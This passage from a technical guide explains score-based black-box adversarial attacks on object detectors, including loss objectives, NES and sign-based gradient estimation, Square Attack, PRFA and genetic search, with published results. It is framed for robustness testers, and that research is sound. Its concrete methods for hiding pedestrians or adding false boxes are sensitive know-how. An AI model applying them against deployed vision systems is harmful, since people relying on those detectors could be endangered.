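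mAP also makes this objective look better than it is for some purposes, because confident false boxes can lower mAP even if every real object remains on the list. Suppose the pedestrian's s − r is 0.90, which adds 0.45 to the loss. If the attack creates three false boxes elsewhere, each with an s − r of 0.80, and counts them in the next query, they add −1.20. The loss falls from 0.45 to −0.75 while the pedestrian is exactly as visible as before. GARSDC's objective is therefore a good choice for causing as many errors as possible, but a poor one for testing whether an attacker can hide a particular person.

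### An objective for each goal

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines vanishing and mislabeling by the list of detections the attacker wants returned. For vanishing, the list is empty, and for mislabeling, it has the original boxes with wrong labels. The paper's fabrication attack instead moves the output as far as possible from the original list. Chow and colleagues had the detector's weights, so they could use its training loss directly. A score-based attacker can aim for similar outcomes with quantities computed from the returned boxes. In the table below, a box "matches" an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. The vanishing objective is ColorFD's with that threshold, and the other two extend the same idea.

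| Goal | The attack succeeds when | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | No box of the object's class matches it | The highest score among matching boxes of the object's class, or 0 if there are none |
| Relabeling | A box of another class matches the object, and no box of its own class does | The highest matching score for the old class, minus the highest matching score for any other class |
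| Adding | The list has a box that matches nothing in the clean image | Minus the highest score among boxes that match nothing |

The relabeling objective is identical to the vanishing objective until a box with another label appears, so the attack may push the pedestrian's score below the confidence threshold and get stuck at 0 with no box. Rejecting any change that leaves the object without a box prevents this. If the attack targets a specific new label, such as "bicycle", the second part of the objective should count only boxes with that label. If the service returns every class score, the ordinary margin on the matching box guides the attack better.

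An attacker trying to add objects can't see early progress because boxes below the confidence threshold aren't returned. The attacker should therefore lower the threshold if the service allows it, or start with a change large enough to produce a false box and then reduce that change. To place an object at a chosen spot, the attacker would count only boxes of the chosen class that match a chosen rectangle. *Daedalus* (2019) floods the list by shrinking the boxes, raising their confidence and moving their centers apart. A score-based attacker sees only the boxes that survive NMS and can count those instead.

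An attacker who wants several objects to vanish usually adds up their values, but the sum can hide progress on individual objects. Suppose a change lowers one aircraft from 0.90 to 0.20 and raises another from 0.10 to 0.90. The total rises from 1.00 to 1.10, so a simple search would discard the change. Guo and colleagues keep a separate value for each aircraft, so their attack can keep the new patches on the first, restore the old ones on the second, and test again. This works because each patch belongs to one aircraft. The useful part of a perturbation that covers the whole image is harder to separate.

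Some losses also include the size of the perturbation. Park and colleagues added its L2 norm, with a weight chosen by binary search. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* balances confidence against noise during the search. PRFA and GARSDC use a fixed perturbation budget instead. A fixed budget is simpler for comparing detectors, because a fall in the loss then always means a change in the detections.

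### How a poor objective makes a weak detector look robust

An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack optimized the wrong quantity. DPatch, an early attack that puts a visible patch in the image, seems to have failed for the second reason. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that DPatch's loss depended mostly on whether the detector recognized the patch as an object, so the loss could fall while the detector still found everything else. A patch trained to maximize a loss that increased when the detector missed real objects reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4 to single digits. Someone who had tested YOLOv3 only with DPatch could have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

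The choice of goal can mislead in the same way. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran PRFA on images with a single detection, under the same L2 limit for each goal, and obtained very different success rates:

| Goal | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR (a transformer-based detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the detection | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| Changing its label | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adding a new one | 55.6% | 86.7% |

Both detectors look almost unbreakable when judged by how many labels an attack changes. RT-DETR is much stronger than the other detector when judged by removed objects, but weaker when judged by added ones. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the poor relabeling results on RT-DETR could come from a loss function that doesn't suit that goal. On YOLOv11, Square Attack changed 5.4% of labels under the same limit, so an attacker could do better than PRFA's 0.2%.

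White-box attacks can produce the same kind of reversal, so running out of queries isn't the only cause. In Chow and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, the vanishing attack left SSD512 with 9.90% mAP and a version of YOLOv3 with 0.31%. When the attack instead assigned each object its least likely label, SSD512 kept 0.77% and YOLOv3 kept 1.73%. Testing only the vanishing attack would have overstated SSD512's resistance to attacks with other goals.

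A few queries can catch a bad objective before it uses up the budget. Painting over the pedestrian should bring the vanishing loss to 0. An edited list with a looser box on the pedestrian should not count as a disappearance. The tester should also check the sign, because the PRFA and GARSDC papers both define a quantity to minimize but then describe keeping candidates with a greater value. During the attack, the tester should record the loss and the actual success side by side. If the loss keeps falling while the pedestrian stays on the list, the objective needs fixing before the result can count as evidence of the detector's robustness.

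## Estimating gradients from score queries

Once an attacker has a loss, they need to know how to change the image to lower it. A white-box attacker computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each image value rises. Moving each value slightly against its gradient lowers the loss. A score-based attacker can't compute the gradient but can estimate it from queries. Researchers developed the main estimation methods on image classifiers, so the measurements below come from classifiers.

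### One value at a time

The simplest method is finite differences. The attacker raises one value by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again:

gᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here L is the loss, x is the image, and eᵢ has a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the loss is the pedestrian's score. If raising one red value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.9202 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.9198, the slope is 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02, so the attacker should lower that value to reduce the score.

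A 640 by 480 color image has 921,600 values, so estimating one full gradient at two queries per value takes 1,843,200 queries. At 100 images a second, a single step takes about five hours. At $2 per 1,000 images, that step costs almost $3,700.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this workable by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses only a function's outputs. ZOO picks 128 input values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, updates those values and picks again. It can also search for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarge it to the target's 299-by-299 input size, which reduces the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072.

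ZOO changed the Inception-v3 classifier's label for 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, per image. A white-box attack succeeded on all 150, with perturbations about a third as large in L2 norm.

A coarse search can fail to find an attack that exists. ZOO could not change the label of one photograph of a bagel with a 32 by 32 perturbation. Chen and colleagues then enlarged the search to 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128 pixels, concentrating on the regions that had changed most. This changed the label to "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, ZOO did not succeed within its limit of 20,000 rounds.

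### All values at once

Natural evolution strategies (NES) changes every value in each query. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) applied this older optimization method to adversarial images.

NES replaces the loss at x with the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of x. Each copy is x + σu, where u is a random direction whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the noise. Moving x doesn't change the loss of any particular image z, but it does change how likely the cloud is to contain z. That likelihood is proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖² / 2σ²), and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. The gradient of the average loss is therefore:

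∇E[L(x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[L(x + σu) · u]

Since u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can query both and combine them. Averaging over n random directions gives the NES estimate:

g = (1/(2nσ)) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

If adding a pattern gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the gradient estimate g includes some of that pattern. Pairing the queries also removes a lot of noise, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels the starting loss exactly. Without pairing, each term would include the starting loss, say 0.92, multiplied by a random direction, and these contributions would average out only over many samples.

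The attacker then takes a projected step:

x ← clip(x − η · sign(g))

Every value moves up or down by the step size η (eta). Clipping then keeps it within ε of the clean image and within the valid range from 0 to 1.

Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a population of 50 (25 pairs). Their pseudocode uses n for the number of pairs, but their text uses it for the number of queries, so an implementation could follow either. At 50 queries per step, a budget of 4,000 queries allows 80 steps. In their test on 1,000 images, NES produced a randomly chosen wrong label 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. A limit of 4,000 queries would have stopped most of those attacks before they succeeded.

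### Why a poor estimate can be enough

On average, 25 random directions capture only about 25/921,600, or 0.0027%, of the gradient's squared length, because the gradient has 921,600 dimensions and the directions are chosen without regard to it. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is the square root of that share, about 0.005, so the two are almost perpendicular. Even after 80 steps, the attack has tried only 2,000 directions, which together capture about 0.2% of the squared length if the gradient stays the same.

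NES can still work because the perturbation budget is large compared with the change the attack needs. In the ZOO experiment, the white-box attack needed a perturbation with an average L2 norm of 0.37. Changing every value of the same image by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 26. If the loss were linear, only about 1.4% of that perturbation's length would need to point in the right direction.

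In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested whether an attack can work with an inaccurate gradient. They took the true gradient, kept the signs of a random 20% of its values and randomized the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. A single step of 0.05 in that direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

They also proved that NES is close to optimal for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Better methods must therefore estimate less than the full gradient or assume something about it.

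### Keeping only the signs

Under an L∞ budget, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the most effective small step depends only on the signs of the gradient. ZO-SignSGD, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, estimates the gradient from queries and keeps only the signs, so a few very large slopes can't dominate the step. Liu and colleagues showed that ZO-SignSGD needs √d times more iterations than the same method with true gradients, where d is the number of values in the image. For our image, √d is 960.

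The NES step above also takes the sign of the estimated gradient, and *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as a projected version of ZO-SignSGD. Testing a defense against both NES and ZO-SignSGD therefore adds less variety than you might expect from their names.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which looks for the signs without estimating the slopes first. It starts with a guess, such as raising every value by ε, then flips all the signs and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. It does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter and so on. If the first guess is right for exactly the first half and every value matters equally, SignHunter recovers all the signs in three queries, whereas flipping the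 values one by one would take 921,601.

Real gradients are less regular. With about 4,000 queries on our image, SignHunter gets down to groups of 450 values and must flip all the values in a group together. But each query uses the full perturbation budget, so any of them may be a successful attack, and there is no σ to tune.

One experiment with SignHunter gives a good reason to run a query attack even on a model that resists transfer attacks. It targeted an ImageNet classifier trained partly on adversarial images from other models. The classifier's error rate was about 27% on clean images, and transfer attacks had raised it to at most 33%. SignHunter raised it to 41% with 20 queries per image and to 91% with 1,000.

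SCLBD ranks SignHunter best among the gradient estimators in BlackboxBench. It is less dominant under an L2 limit, where an attack that changes every value can change each one only slightly.

### Reusing estimates and searching fewer dimensions

NES discards its estimate after every step, although the next gradient is usually similar. In the *Prior Convictions* experiments, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Bandits, the attack in that paper, keeps a running estimate. It makes two versions of the estimate, one with a small random change added and one with the same change subtracted. It tests each version with one query, shifts the estimate toward the better one, and then updates the image. Each step uses two queries, so 4,000 queries allow 2,000 small corrections instead of 80 fresh estimates.

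Neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so Bandits can also divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per color for each tile. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, our image has 3,600 values to estimate instead of 921,600. Tiles can represent only part of the gradient, and 25 random directions then capture about 0.7% of that part's squared length. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) similarly draws the random directions in NES from smooth, low-frequency patterns.

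Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries when successful | Average queries on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reusing estimates | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, reusing estimates and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The average number of queries can be misleading. In the middle row, the average in the second column includes harder images on which NES failed, which is the only reason reusing estimates appears to save no queries.

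### What goes wrong on a detector

All these methods except SignHunter assume that a tiny change to the image causes a tiny, roughly proportional change in the loss. A detector's output can break this assumption in several ways.

The loss can jump when NMS switches from one box to another. In the earlier PRFA example, such a switch on the pedestrian lowered the loss from 0.90 to 0.70. Suppose one of 25 NES pairs has an image on each side of that switch, while the two losses in every other pair differ by 0.0002. That pair then gets 1,000 times the weight of any other, so its random direction makes up almost the entire estimate. Capping the differences limits its weight. Minimizing the highest matching score also helps, because two boxes on the same object have equal scores when they swap, so the swap doesn't make the loss jump. But that loss can still drop suddenly to 0 if the box's score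 falls below the confidence threshold or its IoU falls below the required value.

The loss can also be flat. The detector returns no score for a missing box, so if the box is missing from both queries in every pair, all the differences are 0 and so is the gradient estimate. An attack that hides one pedestrian has this problem only after it has succeeded, although the attacker then can't lower the score further to add a safety margin. An attack that tries to add a car has the problem from the start, and NES can use all 4,000 queries without changing the image.

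Ilyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some labels. To get a photograph of skiers labeled "dog", they started with a picture of a dog and gradually changed it into the photograph of the skiers, using NES to keep "dog" among the returned labels. In their tests on Inception-v3, this method succeeded 93.6% of the time when only the top label and its score were visible, but the median number of queries rose to 49,624, from 11,550 when all scores were visible. Starting from a picture of a car, the same method could make a detector report a car in a scene that has none.

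Rounding can erase the change to the image. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so ZOO's change of h = 0.0001 is lost when the attacker saves the file. With σ = 0.001, only about 5% of the values in an NES query would change, each by a full step. Rounding the scores also hides small differences between them, and some defenses deliberately add noise to the scores.

### When to use these attacks

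Gradient estimation suits detectors that expose their raw candidates before NMS, because the scores of those candidates change more smoothly than the scores of the final detections. It also suits attacks on a purchased device with no query limit, and attacks that have few values to choose. A patch of 10 by 10 color pixels has 300 values, and 25 directions capture about 8% of the squared length of its gradient.

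NES is a poor choice as the only test of a service that returns a short list of boxes. The next section gives measured results for NES, ZO-SignSGD and SignHunter on detectors. Yan and Yin report that the classical score-based attacks have difficulty with some newer classifier designs, including vision transformers, so a failed NES attack on a transformer-based detector is, on its own, weak evidence of robustness.

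### Telling a failed estimate from a robust model

When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran competing attacks with the published settings, the results were worse than expected, so they retuned the attacks. A test of NES on a detector can start with several values of σ, such as 0.001, 0.004 and 0.016. If σ is too small, rounding and noise outweigh the differences in score. If it is too large, the estimate averages over very different images.

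The next step is to record the difference in loss for every pair. Many differences of exactly zero suggest rounding or a missing box. If one difference is far larger than the rest, the loss has probably jumped.

On an open model, the tester can also compute the true gradient of the same loss and compare it with the estimate before taking signs. For our image, a random guess typically has a cosine similarity with the true gradient within about 0.001 of zero, so the 0.005 expected from 25 pairs is detectable. The similarity should double to about 0.01 with 100 pairs. If it doesn't grow, more queries won't help until the tester corrects σ or the loss.

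| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most differences are exactly 0 | Rounding, or no box above the threshold | Raise σ, lower the threshold, or start with a visible object |
| One pair dominates the estimate | A jump from NMS or a threshold | Cap the differences or use scores from before NMS |
| Similarity grows with n, but the attack fails | Too few queries | Raise the budget, use tiles or reuse estimates |
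| The estimate is sound, and a white-box attack also fails | The model may be robust | Run attacks that don't use gradients |

The white-box attack in the last row should use the same loss and perturbation budget. If it succeeds where NES fails, the detector is vulnerable and NES failed to find an adversarial example. If both fail, the tester still has to rule out gradient masking, which can make even the true gradient useless for the attack.

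## Random search over image regions

In random search, the attacker makes a random change to the image, queries the detector, and keeps the change if the loss goes down. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. This method does not need a gradient estimate. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists random search and gradient estimation as the two common ways to minimize the loss in a score-based attack.

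Random search handles some detector behavior that causes problems for NES. It only compares two losses to see which is lower, so a sudden jump in the loss affects one decision to accept or reject a change and can't outweigh the other measurements. If the loss is flat, the attacker wastes a query but doesn't move in a wrong direction. The attacker can also easily stay within a perturbation budget by proposing only changes that satisfy it.

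Almost everything then depends on which changes the attacker proposes.

### SimBA

SimBA, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposes one small step at a time:

1. Pick a random direction from a fixed set, and never pick it again.
2. Add a step of length 0.2 in that direction and query the model.
3. If the true class's score falls, keep the step. If not, subtract the step instead and query again.
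4. If neither version lowers the score, leave the image as it was.

In the simplest set of directions, each one changes a single color value of a single pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses smooth waves across the whole image, taken from the discrete cosine transform that JPEG compression also uses. Adding or subtracting a wave lowered the score for 98% of the waves sampled, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. On a ResNet-50 classifier, SimBA-DCT needed 1,283 queries on average and single-pixel SimBA needed 1,665, and both succeeded on about 98% of images. Better directions may be hard to find, since *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a set from the gradients of surrogate models, and it did no better overall than the waves.

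An attacker who has to send ordinary image files should be careful with SimBA-DCT. On a 224 by 224 image, a step of length 0.2 along one cosine wave changes each value by at most 0.0018. That is less than half a brightness level, so saving the first query as a file erases the change. A step of 0.2 on a single pixel survives because it changes the value by 51 levels.

The directions in SimBA are all perpendicular, so the L2 norm of the perturbation after T accepted steps is 0.2 × √T, which reaches a limit of 5 after 625 steps. No later step can undo an earlier one, so an attack that reaches the limit through mediocre steps cannot replace them with better ones. With this limit and up to 10,000 queries per image, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50, while Square Attack failed on 0.7%.

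SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision. The loss was the highest score among the image's original top three labels, much like the vanishing objective for a detector. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had removed all three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced SimBA's small permanent steps with large ones that later steps can overwrite. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, the attack works like this:

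1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue up or down by the full 0.05, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Inside it, set each color's shift to +0.05 or −0.05, the same for every pixel in the square.
3. Query the model and keep the square if the loss falls.
4. Use smaller squares as the search goes on. The first ones cover 5% of the image, and their area halves eight times over 10,000 queries.

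Like SignHunter, the attack uses the full perturbation budget in every query. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful L∞ perturbations usually have nearly every value at its limit.

The squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. A typical filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and outputs a weighted sum of their values. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can change that sum the most by changing all nine pixels. If the attacker may change 144 pixels, a 12 by 12 square contains 100 complete 3 by 3 windows, a 4 by 36 strip contains 68, and 144 scattered pixels contain almost none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that no shape of the same area contains more complete windows than a square.

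Like the tiles in Bandits, a uniform square uses the fact that neighboring pixels have similar gradients. In the ideal case, where the gradient is the same across a square 100 pixels wide, the effects of all 10,000 pixels add up to 10,000 times the effect of one. With a random sign for each pixel, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about 100 times the effect of one pixel.

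Tests on ResNet-50 show how much each choice matters:

| Region changed | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per color | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per color | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per color | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

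On the same classifier, SignHunter needed an average of 129 queries and Bandits needed 727. Producing a specific wrong label takes many more queries than producing any wrong label. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries for any wrong label and 4,584 for a randomly chosen one.

These query counts may not hold for newer networks. SCLBD found that a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 did. The argument about filters still partly applies to transformer-based detectors such as DETR and RT-DETR, because both pass the image through a convolutional network first.

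Square Attack is also useful when the tester has the model's weights, because it can reveal gradient masking. For example, one defense averaged a classifier's output over random changes to the image. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under a gradient-based white-box attack but 0.4% under Square Attack.

### Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the same loop for L0 budgets, where the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount. It picks k pixels at random and sets each of their color values to 0 or 1, so each pixel takes one of eight extreme colors, such as pure red or white. For each query, it swaps some of these pixels for new ones with new random colors and keeps the swap if the loss falls. It swaps a smaller share of the pixels as the search progresses.

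Gradients are of little help in attacks that change only a few pixels. They show the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, but the attacker needs to know the effect of a large one, such as turning a gray pixel pure red. By changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, Sparse-RS raised ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8%, while the better of two white-box attacks with the same limit reached 81.2%. Sparse-RS is therefore worth including in a test with an L0 budget even when the tester has white-box access.

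Another version, Patch-RS, searches for both the contents and the position of a square patch. It lets the patch move a long way at first, then gradually limits it to shorter moves. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, under 1% of the image, changed ResNet-50's prediction for 79.5% of images within 10,000 queries.

### How PRFA searches

PRFA adapts Square Attack to detectors. Liang and colleagues first tried four attacks designed for classifiers on detectors, and Square Attack worked best. They noticed that its perturbation gradually gathered around the objects, so they designed PRFA to start there:

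1. Mark the regions that probably contain objects. The attacker can use another detector for this, but in the reported experiments PRFA used only the target's own boxes.
2. Place one or more squares at random positions in those regions.
3. Flip the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, split either vertically or horizontally. Each square becomes two rectangles with opposite shifts.
4. Query the detector, compute the PRFA objective and keep the new perturbation if it scores better.

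The first square covers 5% of the image. On a 640 by 480 image its side is √(0.05 × 640 × 480), or about 124 pixels, so each half is 124 by 62. That is wider than the 100-pixel pedestrian in the street photograph. The published schedule then shrinks the squares and reduces how many the attack places at once:

| Queries | Share of the image per square | Side of the square | Squares per query |
|---|---|---|---|
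| Up to 20 | 5% | 124 pixels | 4 |
| 20 to 100 | 2.5% | 88 pixels | 2 |
| 100 to 400 | 1.25% | 62 pixels | 1 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 44 pixels | 1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 31 pixels | 1 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 22 pixels | 1 |

The attack is therefore "parallel" for only the first 100 queries. Placing four squares at once covers more of the image per query, but the attacker has to keep or discard all four together and may lose three useful squares because of one harmful one.

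The schedule also reduces the square size at 4,000 and 8,000 queries, but a 4,000-query attack barely reaches the first reduction and never reaches the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale Square Attack's schedule to fit the query budget. Anyone running PRFA with a different budget should do the same, or the squares may still be large when the queries run out.

Liang and colleagues found in their experiments that different noise in different parts of an object made the detector more likely to split it into several boxes, which is how they explain the sign flip. They also give a mathematical argument, but it depends on rough approximations, so the measured effect of the flip is better evidence.

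Searching only inside the boxes can miss pixels worth changing. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that for 62% of the images they tested on YOLOv11, some of the pixels BlackCAtt would target lay outside the box. The boxes are still a sensible place to start, because simple changes to the pixels inside the box removed more detections than changes to those outside (7.8% against 3.3%). But an attacker who wants to add a car to an empty stretch of road has no box there to search.

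### What the convergence argument assumes

Liang and colleagues argue that PRFA's search converges, and that using several squares speeds it up. After Q queries with P squares each, they find that the average squared gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(QP). The argument assumes that:

- the function being minimized is smooth, with a gradient that can't change faster than some fixed rate;
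- each random step gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average and has limited variance.

A detector with a confidence threshold and NMS doesn't meet the smoothness assumption, because both can make the loss jump. The PRFA objective also jumps at a score of 0.90.

The other assumption is doubtful too. The search takes either a full-sized step or none, which isn't an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved convergence only for a version of Square Attack that gives every pixel in the square its own random sign and doesn't clip the image to its limits, so their proof doesn't cover the uniform squares they use. If the gradient alternates between positive and negative like a checkerboard, the effects inside any uniform square with an even side cancel exactly, so no such square can follow the gradient. Flipping the sign of half the square usually doesn't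 help, because the effects within each half cancel too.

The evidence for PRFA has to come from experiments. Even a valid proof would show only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the detector might still detect the pedestrian there. The predicted speed-up would also apply to only 2.5% of a 4,000-query attack, because P falls to 1 after 100 queries.

### The PRFA experiment

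Liang and colleagues described PRFA as the first query-based black-box attack on object detection. They tested it on the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 4,000 queries per image (4,040 for ZO-SignSGD). All the attacks used the PRFA objective. The table shows the mAP that remained:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
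| NES | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| SignHunter | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| PRFA | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

All four detectors are now old and use NMS. FCOS predicts boxes without anchors, and ATSS changes how a detector chooses its training examples.

In the table, random search did much better than the gradient estimators. NES barely affected any of the detectors, as you might expect with only about 80 steps and a loss that jumps. PRFA's advantage over Square Attack was much smaller. On Faster R-CNN, PRFA lowered mAP to 0.21, compared with 0.28 for Square Attack, but the difference was only 0.01 on YOLOv3, and Square Attack did slightly better on FCOS. PRFA needed fewer queries on average on every detector, although the difference on ATSS was only five.

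Those averages were high for PRFA, from 2,949 to 3,500 queries. Many of the attacks probably used their whole budget without meeting PRFA's condition for success, that every object be missed or mislabeled. PRFA also reduced detection accuracy more for large objects than for small ones. On Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 0.74 to 0.27 for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels, but only from 0.28 to 0.16 for those smaller than 32 by 32. This may be because the squares are larger than these small objects for most of the first 2,000 queries.

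The team also added PRFA's parts to a plain square search on Faster R-CNN:

| Search | mAP left | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squares anywhere in the image | 0.28 | 3,787 |
| Squares in likely object regions | 0.26 | 3,667 |
| The same, with the sign flip | 0.24 | 3,342 |
| The same, with several squares but no flip | 0.22 | 3,513 |
| Full PRFA | 0.21 | 3,331 |

Using several squares lowered mAP the most, which is surprising because the attack does this only in the first 100 queries. The early squares are the largest, so those queries may determine much of the final pattern.

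The flip mainly saves queries. Liang and colleagues credit it with 97% of the reduction in queries, but that figure depends on the order in which they added the parts. The flip saves 325 queries if added before the use of several squares, and 182 if added after. In the second case, it lowers mAP only from 0.22 to 0.21. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP rises from 0.40 to 0.41, so there is little sign that the flip helps to hide objects completely.

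### Transfer between detectors

The adversarial images also worked on detectors that the attack had never queried. Each row below shows the detector that PRFA attacked, and each column the detector that then received the images:

| Images made against | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ATSS | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
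| FCOS | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Images made to attack FCOS cut YOLOv3's mAP to 0.16, while attacking YOLOv3 directly cut it only to 0.24, so the direct attack hadn't found the worst perturbation within the budget.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues made images with three white-box attacks on Faster R-CNN. These images reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.05 or less, but each of the other detectors still had an mAP of at least 0.39. When PRFA made the images by attacking Faster R-CNN, the other detectors' mAP was 0.30 or less.

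It isn't clear how much of this transfer comes from the search. Blocks of strong color might confuse most convolutional detectors wherever they land. Square Attack's random stripes alone fooled the VGG-16 classifier on at least half of the images, before the search made any changes. The reported PRFA results don't include a comparison with unoptimized patterns. Testers can add one with two extra queries per image, one with random stripes and one with random squares at full strength. If mAP falls almost as far as it does after 4,000 queries, the detector is weak against strong noise in general, and the search has added little.

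### Local optima and luck

A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, where every change it tries makes the loss worse even though a much better perturbation exists elsewhere. Large early squares reduce this risk because one change can replace a big part of the pattern, but the squares used near the end are too small to do that.

On a detector, a poor objective can create additional local optima. In the earlier example, box 2 replaced box 1 on the pedestrian. Box 1 now has a score of 0.85 and box 2 has 0.92, so NMS returns box 2 and the PRFA loss is 0.70. If the next change lowers box 2's score to 0.80, NMS returns box 1 again, at 0.85. With λ = 1 and a best rival score of 0.03, the loss rises to 0.82 and the search rejects the change, even though the highest score on the pedestrian fell from 0.92 to 0.85. An attack that minimizes the highest matching score would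 keep the change.

The result also depends on the random seed, which seems to matter more when the model is harder to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times with different seeds. The average number of queries was 72 on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 2, and 299 on a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with a standard deviation of 47.

Liang and colleagues give one result for each attack and detector, and don't report how much results vary between seeds. With 100 images, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in mAP could easily be chance, including Square Attack's lead on FCOS. The paper also gives two figures for PRFA on medium-sized objects with FCOS, 0.29 and 0.22, although the overall mAP is 0.23 in both places. The discrepancy could come from a second run or a mistake.

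Random search is still a standard choice for attacking newer detectors. Navaratnarajah and colleagues used Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS as baselines on YOLOv11 and RT-DETR.

Testers should run each attack with at least three seeds and report the spread of the results. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, they should also count an image as broken if any run succeeds, and add up the queries from all the runs. Four runs of 1,000 queries use as many queries as one run of 4,000, but may do better if the search tends to get stuck early, and worse if it is still improving at 1,000. Plotting the loss against the number of queries for a few images shows which is happening.

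## Evolutionary search and help from other models

Square Attack and PRFA try to improve a single perturbation. An evolutionary search keeps several candidates, called a population, and builds new ones from the best. The population can start with perturbations made on surrogate models. In GARSDC, an evolutionary attack designed for detectors, starting with these perturbations seems to matter more than the evolution.

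### How a population search works

A genetic algorithm, the most familiar kind of evolutionary search, repeats these steps:

1. Query the detector with each candidate and compute its fitness, a number that is higher for better candidates. An attacker can use the loss with its sign reversed.
2. Choose parents, favoring the fitter candidates.
3. Build a child by taking some regions of the perturbation from one parent and the rest from the other (crossover).
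4. Change a few of the child's values at random (mutation).
5. Replace the weakest candidates with the children and start again.

Crossover can combine separate successes. Suppose the pedestrian in the street photograph is on the left and the car is on the right, and the attacker minimizes the sum of their scores. With invented numbers:

| Candidate | Pedestrian's score | Car's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
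| Clean image | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Parent 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Parent 2 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Child with the left half of parent 1 and the right half of parent 2 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

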